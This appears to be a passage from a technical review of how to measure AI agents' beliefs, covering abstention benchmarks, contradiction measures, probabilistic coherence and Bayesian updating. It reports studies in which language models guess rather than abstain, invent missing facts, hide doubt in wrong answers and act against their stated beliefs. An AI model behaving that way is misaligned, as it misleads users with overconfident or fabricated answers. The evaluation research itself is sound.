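| 1 | 0.50 | 65 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 30 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −75 | 25 |

The 2025 version pairs a break-even confidence of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the penalty shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below the break-even point.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea in school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A single model can then adjust its behaviour to each penalty and do well under all of them. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

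One test of the idea used four leading models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, the method beat a single answer for every model. It could do so even at a penalty of zero because the model then chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

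The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. Without the double check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues dispute some researchers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable, which would limit what any change in grading could achieve. They argue that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would not be very useful, however. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. Accuracy scores would still reward guessing on those questions, even with the search tools and better models that others expect to solve the problem.

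Yona and colleagues raise the harder objection that abstaining makes a model withhold many correct answers. They would prefer it to hedge its doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but argue that three categories are better than two. This is a fair defence of a practical reform, but it doesn't answer the objection. No penalty gives credit for a useful hedge, though scoring stated probabilities would.

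The proof shows that guessing maximises accuracy, but it does not show how much of the guessing in real models is caused by the way developers grade them. Training experiments that compare different rewards, such as Damani and colleagues' work on RLCR, provide more direct evidence on this question.

The argument also doesn't apply to tests that include unknown states and give credit for recognising them.

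### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. A question may be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, it has a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, it is unclear what the user wants, or necessary details are missing. For example, one question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram leaves out the dog's weight.

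"Unknown" isn't the best reply to all of these. A question with a false premise calls for a correction, and an unclear one calls for a question in return. AbstentionBench therefore counts any reply that avoids a direct answer by expressing doubt or explaining the difficulty. It uses three scores:

recall = correct abstentions / questions that call for abstention

precision = correct abstentions / all abstentions

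F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the same as unknown-state accuracy. The agent in the boxes example has a recall of 0.70, a precision of 28/34 = 0.82 and an F1 of 0.76. An agent that always says "unknown" has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.57.

Recall here is the share of questions a model should have declined to answer that it did decline. Across 20 models, it ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, including on mathematics and science questions. When a problem lacked essential information, the reasoning models often invented it.

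The reasoning models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models can partly detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Better instructions can help, since a prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models.

These results are better evidence about the effects of training than about current models, since newer models have replaced all of those tested. The comparison of reasoning training uses only two pairs of models. A small language model identified which replies were abstentions, with 88% accuracy on a sample labelled by people, so small differences between models mean little.

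Kirichenko and colleagues paired some mathematics and science questions with unanswerable copies, which they made by deleting the information before the final question. In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) also paired questions with a text that contained the answer, the same text without it, and an irrelevant text. Matched versions make it harder for a model to succeed by recognising the style of unanswerable questions. But deleting information creates an unknown state only if the model can't answer from memory or is told to use only the text, as models were in Di Scala and colleagues' test.

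### AA-Omniscience

A different test, AA-Omniscience, measures what models know without search tools, so its unknown states are facts that others know but the model doesn't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated system to write 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. With N questions in total,

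index = 100 × (right − wrong) / N

accuracy = right / N

hallucination rate = wrong / (N − right)

Partly correct answers and abstentions add nothing to the index. A wrong answer costs one point, which makes the break-even confidence 50%.

The hallucination rate resembles one minus unknown-state accuracy if we treat every question the model doesn't answer correctly as unknown to it. A lucky guess therefore counts as knowledge. The rate is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

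At launch, only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, and the best scored 4.8, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen rapidly since then. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the models have probably improved more than these figures show.

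Models with similar index scores can behave very differently. Applying the formulas to the figures that Artificial Analysis published gives the missing figures for two of the leaders.

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, but it also answers most of the questions it should decline. It would have the higher score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.54 points. An earlier release shows the same tension. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

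Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses, and one has partly done so. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations a weight of 5%. If the index combines the two scores without rescaling them, a model whose accuracy and hallucination rate are both 50% raises its expected score by guessing only when its chance of being right is above about two in three.

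## Contradiction counts

A contradiction is a set of claims that an agent holds at the same time and that cannot all be true. An evaluator can count contradictions without knowing which claims are true, so the method works even for questions that nobody will be able to settle for years. But the count depends on what the evaluator treats as a contradiction and on how many chances the agent had to contradict itself.

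### Four kinds of clash

| Clash | Example |
|---|---|
| Between current claims | One report lists the ball in box 1 as both red and blue |
| With an earlier claim | The agent says that the ball is red and ten steps later treats it as blue, without explanation |
| With the evidence | The agent opens the box, sees a red ball and still reports blue |
| Between belief and action | The agent reports that the ball is red and then submits "blue" |

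An agent that openly revises a claim is not contradicting itself. Suppose it says "red" after two "red" readings and then, after four "blue" ones, says it now thinks the ball is blue. It no longer holds the earlier claim, and counting the change as a contradiction would penalise it for learning. A silent switch is harder to classify, because a user can't tell whether the agent changed its mind or lost track of its earlier claim. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, flag any run in which an agent asserts one value and later relies on a contradictory one. As worded, that label would also apply to an honest correction.

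Noisy readings never strictly contradict a claim. Answering "certainly blue" after two "red" readings is unsupported certainty, and an evaluator who also counts it as a contradiction counts the same fault twice.

The four kinds need separate totals because an agent can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) had language models run interactive stories. Kimi-K2.5's conflict rate was 11% with what the player had said and 54% with the plot commitments it was supposed to keep.

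### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose an agent makes three claims:

- Box 1 or box 2 holds a red ball ("A or B").
- Box 1 does not hold a red ball ("not A").
- Box 2 does not hold a red ball ("not B").

Any two of these three claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so an evaluator who compares claims two at a time will miss the contradiction.

Checking claims three at a time can also miss contradictions. If an agent says that boxes 1 and 2 match, 2 and 3 match, 3 and 4 match, and 4 and 1 differ, any three of the claims are consistent but all four together are not. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes such loops of any length. A loop is consistent only if the number of "differ" claims is even, so switching any one claim between "match" and "differ" makes a consistent loop inconsistent, or an inconsistent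 loop consistent. With 100 claims, an evaluator could make all 4,950 pairwise comparisons and still miss the contradiction.

### Minimal inconsistent sets

A minimal inconsistent set is a set of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The three claims about boxes 1 and 2 form such a set. Logicians have built many measures on this idea. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) describes a "drastic" measure, which is 1 if there is any contradiction and 0 otherwise. It also describes counts of the minimal inconsistent sets and of the claims that appear in them. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) adds a count that gives larger sets less weight, because a clash between two claims is more obvious than one that takes ten. The weight is often one divided by the size of the set. *On the measure of conflicts*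 (2014) includes the smallest repair, the fewest claims that must be removed to break every minimal inconsistent set.

These measures can rank two agents differently. Suppose agent X says that box 1 is red, that box 1 is blue, that box 2 or box 3 is red, that box 2 is blue and that box 3 is blue. Agent Y says that every ball is blue and that boxes 1, 2 and 3 each hold a red ball.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
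|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal inconsistent sets | 2 | 3 |
| Claims involved | 5 | 4 |
| Weighted count | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.50 |
| Smallest repair | 2 | 1 |

Y has more contradictions, but they all disappear if it drops the claim that every ball is blue.

An agent has made at least as many false claims as its smallest repair removes, because removing all the false claims would leave only true ones, which cannot contradict each other. X has made at least two false claims and Y at least one, though Y has made three if every ball really is blue. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, so evaluators often have to approximate it for large sets of claims.

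### Chances to contradict

Each of these measures rises or stays the same when an agent makes another claim, so an agent can score worse by saying more, but never better. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of opportunities for contradiction, which can be counted in several ways.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave language models bundles of related questions about one set of facts. The model marks each statement as "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". A program translates the definite answers into logic, and a solver checks after each one whether all the answers so far are compatible with the facts and with each other. Three of the resulting measures are

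set consistency = share of bundles with no contradiction at the end

prefix consistency = share of steps at which everything so far is compatible

contradiction density = share of steps at which a compatible set becomes incompatible

Unless the agent withdraws something, a bundle can become incompatible only once, so contradiction density does not count any later contradictions. In a bundle of eight questions, an agent that first contradicts itself at the second question has a density of 1/8, and so does one that does so only at the eighth. Their prefix consistencies are 1/8 and 7/8, respectively.

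An answer of "unknown" commits the agent to nothing, so an agent that always gives it scores perfectly on all three measures. To check for this, Salla and colleagues tracked the share of "unknown" answers. It stayed between 17 and 19% while their method, which repairs contradictions as the solver finds them, raised set consistency from 0.56 to 0.94. The solver would still miss the mismatch if an agent said that boxes 1 and 2 both hold red balls, then answered "unknown" about box 1.

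Longer tasks also give agents more opportunities to contradict themselves. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), only 43.9% of the first contradictions that leading models produced within 20 steps had appeared by step 10, so a ten-step test would have missed more than half of them. Comparing agents over the same number of steps helps, but steps are not always the right unit. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, GPT-5.2 lasted 32.9 turns on average and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 15.9, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still got further through the story. It was therefore less consistent than GPT-5.2 per turn but more consistent for the amount of plot it covered.

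### Incoherent probabilities and sure losses

Probabilities can also contradict each other. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A, and treats these as fair prices for bets that pay 1.00 if they win. It will pay 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 for the two bets. Exactly one will win, so the agent always gets back 1.00 and loses 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the agent's probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, an opponent would buy both bets from it for 0.90 and collect 1.00. Bruno de Finetti proved that a sure loss is possible exactly when the agent's probabilities break the rules of probability.

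Incoherence can be harder to spot than two probabilities with the wrong sum. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability should not be higher than the first.

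Filbry and colleagues record only whether a violation occurs, because an opponent can make the profit as large as they like by raising the stakes. This counts probabilities of 0.501 and 0.500 the same as 0.9 and 0.9. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, solve this by limiting the total stake to 1. In the example, the opponent stakes 0.50 on each side and makes a guaranteed 0.05. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, here 0.55 and 0.45, measured by the larger of the two changes. Evidence-based posteriors are coherent, so at least one of the agent's two probabilities must be 0.05 or more away from what its evidence supports. The guaranteed profit is therefore a minimum for the agent's error, as the smallest repair is for definite claims.

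*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a logarithmic version that penalizes violations more heavily near 0 and 1. The pair 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.010, just enough to fail the paper's test. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.057, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.10.

### Does inconsistency predict forecasting error?

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to AI forecasters, asking each related question separately. They compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores on two sets of questions, one from forecasting platforms and one generated from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

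| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined check predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting, so much of the correlation may reflect general ability. The check on conditional probabilities was much more informative, but these figures are uncertain because there were so few forecasters.

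Some checks are weak enough that an agent can pass them by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues note that such an agent passes three checks, and their formulas show that it passes seven. It fails only three, and violations of those three best predicted errors on the news questions.

They also tried to improve a forecaster by replacing its probabilities with the nearest consistent ones. This made it more consistent on the checks they used to adjust the probabilities, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. The reason may be that the adjustment gains little and can make individual forecasts worse. Changing 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the average Brier score of the two forecasts only slightly, from 0.205 to 0.2025 if A is true and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it is false. If A is true, the forecast for A itself gets worse.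 *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* argues for responding to a contradiction by going back to the evidence and reasoning behind each number instead.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a share's next-day return. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. This correlation may be inflated because some of the models had training data from after the test dates, and a model that remembered the outcomes would have been both accurate and coherent.

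Incoherence also depended on the prompt. Adding a news headline about the company increased it, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models were highly consistent, for instance when judging whether bitcoin would end the year above $200,000 and above $220,000. Those were outcomes of a single forecasting event, whereas Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. Models can be compared fairly only if they get the same events in the same format.

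### The belief-action gap

When an agent acts against its belief, the size of the clash depends on how much it expected to lose. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, define

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

and calculate both values from the agent's own belief. If the right colour is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, an agent that believes "red, 0.94" and answers "blue" has a gap of 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. An agent that believes "red, 0.80" and answers "red" has a gap of zero even if the ball is blue, because ignorance and bad luck are not contradictions.

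Okcu and colleagues tested the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world described in text, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its estimated beliefs became vaguer as it reasoned. The researchers conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

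Part of the fall may occur because the average values of the four possible moves tend to be closer together when a belief is spread over many positions, so even a badly chosen move has a small gap. The researchers also estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be in the same units.

The contradiction is more direct in three decisions where the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Similarly, the agents described earlier answered while their notes still listed several possibilities. But three cases are too few to show how common the fault is, and the separate question may have prompted the model to use information that it didn't use when it moved.

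Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in betting. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events and then let them bet at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and a model's accuracy did not reliably predict how well its bets matched its beliefs. However, the models saw the market's probability only when they bet. That probability is evidence about the event, so some mismatches may have arisen because the models revised their estimates without saying so.

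### Conflicts left out of the answer

Sun and colleagues studied what agents do when evidence conflicts with what they already believe. For their more realistic tests, they chose questions that a model confidently got wrong without tools, then let an agent built on that model search for the answer. A second model judged each run on three measures:

- **Identify:** how accurately the agent's intermediate steps distinguish these questions from controls (an F1 score).
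- **Solve:** of the runs where the agent noticed a conflict, the share in which it followed up with a new tool call and then finished properly.
- **Escalate:** of the wrong final answers, the share that admitted any uncertainty.

The contrast was greatest on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches.

| Agent | Right answers | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 8.3% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 41.0% |
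| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 55.2% | 90.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% |

Claude Code was much better at noticing conflicts, but it expressed no doubt in any of its roughly 50 wrong answers. Higher accuracy correlated with lower rates of Solve and Escalate across agents and tasks.

In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the agents mentioned the right one most often in the first tenth of the run. This shows that they often came across the right answer early and failed to use it, though mentioning it doesn't mean they noticed a conflict.

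A short instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised GPT-5's Escalate rate from 1.6% to 60.7% on MoNaCo, another set of research questions, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The rise is hard to interpret because Escalate covers only wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would score 100%. Telling good judgement from blanket caution also requires the same rate for right answers.

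The judge model's labels are also uncertain. In samples of 50, they matched the majority label from three people for 70% of the Identify labels and 72% of the Escalate labels. Labels from two other judge models matched the judge's 86 to 92% of the time, so agreement between models overstates how closely their labels match human judgement.

### Measuring repair

An agent that notices its contradictions and resolves them is better than one that leaves them in place, even if both produce the same number. The simplest measure is

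repair rate = contradictions resolved / contradictions detected

*BeliefShift* (2026) uses a version of this measure for contradictions in what a user has said over several sessions. Its formula gives each case a score of 0 or 1, but its instructions to human raters allow partial credit for acknowledging a contradiction without reconciling it. An agent could therefore score 0.5 by resolving half of the contradictions or by earning half credit on all of them. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, also propose measuring repair. They argue that ordinary training discourages repair because it treats a pause to sort out a problem as just a worse answer.

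An agent can remove every contradiction by withdrawing everything it has said, so a repair rate should be reported with a second measure. He et al. use the share of sound claims that survive. They gave models sets of about 30 claims containing two to six planted contradictions and asked for the largest consistent subset. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the sound claims. When a program used the same model to locate each minimal inconsistent set and then removed as few claims as it could, 96.8% survived. On a second dataset, where the conflicts were often simpler, asking the model directly worked slightly better (98.4% against 95.8%). Neither rate shows whether the agent dropped the right claim, which depends on its rules for resolving a contradiction.

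### Do fewer contradictions mean better beliefs?

The argument for using contradictions as a measure of belief quality runs as follows:

1. True claims cannot contradict each other.
2. Every contradiction therefore contains at least one false claim.
3. An agent with fewer contradictions therefore has fewer false claims.

The last step doesn't follow. Contradictions set a minimum for the number of false claims but no maximum. An agent that says every ball is red never contradicts itself and is wrong about half of the boxes. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. An agent that makes no claims also never contradicts itself.

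The last step can still be true on average if errors are independent. An agent that occasionally misreads a label makes false claims that contradict its true ones, so its contradictions increase with its errors. But errors with a common cause, such as a faulty sensor or a false document, tend to be consistent with each other.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a more sophisticated defence of coherence in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They study methods that improve a model without correct answers to learn from, by revising its responses until each is predictable from the others. These methods have matched training on correct answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a certain family of methods, this approach protects best against overfitting if the model's initial expectations are the closest available approximation to the truth. The proof therefore supports coherence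 only where those expectations are good, and it concerns predictability rather than logical consistency.

Consistency can be a fault when the record contains something false. *PAIR* (2026) constructs cases where the history of a task contains an error and the correct next step contradicts that error. A measure that compares each step only with earlier ones would penalise the agent for correcting it.

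The count may also be wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that contradictions rose from 0.43% of explanations with the fewest reasoning words to 1.89% of those with the most. But it counts an explanation as contradictory if it contains statements in favour of both waiting and eating, the agent's two options. An agent that weighs the options with words like "although" is likely to write both, so some of the explanations counted as contradictory may only show deliberation.

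Even a good judge can invent more contradictions than it finds, because most pairs of claims are consistent. Thirty claims make 435 pairs. If four of them clash, a judge that catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 2% of consistent pairs will report about 12 on average, of which more than eight are false alarms. An evaluator who has measured both error rates on planted examples can correct the total:

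(12.2 − 0.02 × 435) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 4

The correction recovers the right number on average, but it doesn't identify which of the 12 are real.

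## The direction and size of belief updates

An agent can avoid every contradiction and still respond badly to new evidence. It may barely change its confidence when the evidence is strong, change it too much when the evidence is weak, or change it in the wrong direction. Evaluators who can compute a posterior can compare each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Otherwise, they can check for patterns that would not appear in a rational agent's updates.

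### Updates in decibans

Changes in probability are awkward to compare. One "red" reading should raise the probability of a red ball from 0.50 to 0.80, from 0.80 to 0.94, or from 0.94 to 0.98. The increases shrink although the readings are equally informative. The odds, however, grow by a factor of four each time, and taking logarithms turns equal factors into equal steps. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and decibans are one way to express it:

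decibans = 10 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.50 is 0 decibans, 0.80 is 6.0 and 0.94 is 12.0. Each "red" reading should add 6.0 decibans wherever the agent starts, and each "blue" reading should subtract 6.0. An evaluator can then compute

update ratio = change in the agent's decibans / change that the evidence warrants

An agent that moves only from 0.50 to 0.65 after a "red" reading has moved 2.7 decibans, or 45% of what the evidence warrants.

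| Confidence after one "red" | Change in decibans | Update ratio | Kind of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.8 | −0.29 | Wrong-way |
| 0.65 | 2.7 | 0.45 | Under-reaction |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 1 | Bayesian |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 2.12 | Over-reaction |

The ratio measures each update from the agent's own earlier confidence, so it doesn't count earlier mistakes again. If the agent at 0.65 gets a second "red" reading and moves to 0.88, the second update has exactly the right direction and size, even though the posterior based on all the evidence is 0.94.

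The ratio is undefined when the evidence warrants no update, because its denominator is zero. The evaluator should then report any movement in decibans instead. Claims of complete certainty correspond to infinitely many decibans, so the evaluator should count them separately. Rounding also matters more near certainty, because a change from 0.98 to 0.99 is 3.1 decibans, while a change from 0.50 to 0.51 is only 0.2.

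An average ratio can hide opposite faults. Suppose an agent moves 3 decibans after every reading, however accurate the sensor is. Its ratio is 1.70 for a sensor that is right 60% of the time and 0.23 for one that is right 95% of the time. People seem to have a similar fault. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that they react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Ratios are therefore more informative when reported separately for each strength of evidence.

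### Coin flips in BayesBench

In BayesBench, Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each flip, they compared the model's probability of heads with the ideal probability, which is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) if every bias is equally likely at the start.

The models usually updated in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models also gave noticeably different answers when they saw the same flips all at once instead of one at a time, so some of their error came from the format.

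The larger models' over-reaction is harder to interpret. The researchers prompted the model to predict the next flip and read its confidence from the probability of the answer "heads". A model that always names the more likely side would put nearly all its probability on "heads" for the 75% coin, even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

A model can also update a belief well but fail to use it when making predictions. In the film-rating task, larger models were better at inferring a viewer's type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of that viewer's next rating.

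### A test without the right answer

A rational agent cannot expect its confidence to rise or fall on average. If it expected to be surer tomorrow, it would already have a reason to be surer today. For example, an ideal reasoner whose confidence is 0.80 after one "red" reading has a 68% chance of rising to 0.94 after the next reading and a 32% chance of falling to 0.50, so its expected confidence is still 0.80.

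Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use it to test whether people change their minds too much or too little. They define movement as the squared change in probability and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.50 and zero at certainty. If p is the old probability and p′ the new one, some algebra gives

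(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since p′ equals p on average, the right side averages zero, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For one box reading, movement is 0.30² = 0.09, and uncertainty falls by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

However, the first reading can't reveal a bad agent, because at p = 0.50 the factor 2p − 1 is zero and the two sides match whatever the agent does. For example, an agent that moves to 0.65 has 0.0225 on both sides. The second reading reveals the difference. The agents in the table change their log-odds by the same amount after every reading.

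| Agent | Confidence after first reading | Expected movement at second | Expected fall in uncertainty at second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reacts | 0.65 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Bayesian | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Over-reacts | 0.95 | 0.066 | −0.034 |

The under-reacting agent's beliefs move too little to account for the certainty it gains. The over-reacting agent's beliefs move a lot, and on average it becomes less certain than it was after the first reading.

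An agent can also fail the test because its model of the world is wrong. If the sensor is right only 70% of the time, an agent that assumes 80% and follows Bayes' rule will reach 0.80 after one reading and then fall to 0.76 on average after the second. Passing is also weak evidence that an agent updates correctly. An agent that ignores the sensor and always reports 0.50 passes, because its belief never moves and its uncertainty never falls.

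If a question will eventually be settled, a rational forecaster's expected total movement (the sum of squared changes in the forecast) equals the initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 0.50. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.50 has at most a 5% chance of a total above 2.69. Eight swings between 0.20 and 0.80 add up to 2.88, so they are strong evidence of a fault even on one question.

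Low movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in belief, does not show under-reaction on a single question. If a politician will win an election unless they make a blunder first, a rational observer becomes slightly surer of a win with each day that passes without one, and the squares of these small changes add up to very little. A rise from 0.50 to 0.80 produces movement of 0.09 in one step but only 0.003 in 30 equal steps. Small, frequent updates are therefore right when evidence arrives in small pieces. They suggest under-reaction only if, over many questions, the forecaster's total gain in certainty exceeds the total movement.

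### Forecasters, an algorithm and a market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of probabilities. A ratio of 1 is what they would expect from a rational forecaster.

| Source | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters, world politics | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a baseball algorithm | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting market, sport | 286,257 | 1.046 |

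The forecasters changed their minds 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Random error in their reports would also create extra movement, but it could explain all of the excess only if reports near 50% varied by about 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. The tendency also persisted among people who made more forecasts than average, with a correlation of 0.71 between their excess movement in the first and second halves of a year. The excess alone can't identify the cause, because over-reacting to news and neglecting earlier information both increase it. The project paid forecasters for taking part, not for accuracy, so the 20% figure may not apply to competitors in a tournament.

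Excluding the smallest trades lowered Betfair's ratio to 1.012, so much of its excess was probably trading noise. The baseball algorithm was well calibrated but still failed the test. It estimates a team's chances from past games in similar situations. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may use a fact at one moment and ignore it at the next, for example if it considers only the current score and not how the game reached it. Each probability can then match how often teams win in that situation, even though the changes from one probability to the next are predictable.

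### The Martingale Score

A language model's confidence can also change while it reasons, without any new observations. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model rate the belief expressed at each step and then fitted a line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.10, a belief of 0.80 rises by 0.06 more per step than a belief of 0.20. He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

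The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since replaced. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions about academic papers and 0.103 for controversial opinions. Asking the models to think critically made little difference on average. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

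Errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the second model rates the first belief too high by chance, the next change will tend to be downward, which lowers M.

The name "entrenchment" is still too narrow for what the score detects. The under-reacting boxes agent scores about 0.25 at the second reading because further readings tend to push its confidence away from 0.5. A cautious first impression also produces a positive score. If an agent with one reading first says 0.65 or 0.35, then reasons its way to the correct 0.80 or 0.20, its score is 1. On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, so the models' drift was probably not just a harmless correction of this kind.

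Some philosophers reject the premise of these tests. Kevin Dorst argues that it can be rational to predict which way your beliefs will change, for instance on politically divisive questions. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes his argument. The dispute doesn't affect the boxes, where the prior and the sensor's accuracy determine every posterior, but it is a reason for caution about controversial opinions, where He and colleagues found the highest scores.

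### Equal confidence, unequal evidence

Two agents can state the same confidence and still be right to react differently to the next observation. Suppose one agent knows that a coin is fair, and another considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2. After seeing one head, the first agent should stay at 1/2, while the second should move to 2/3. Before any flips, the first agent therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the second gives it 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

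| What the agent knows | Heads | Two heads | Heads, after seeing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 heads in 40 flips | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 1 head in 2 flips | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Nothing about the bias | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

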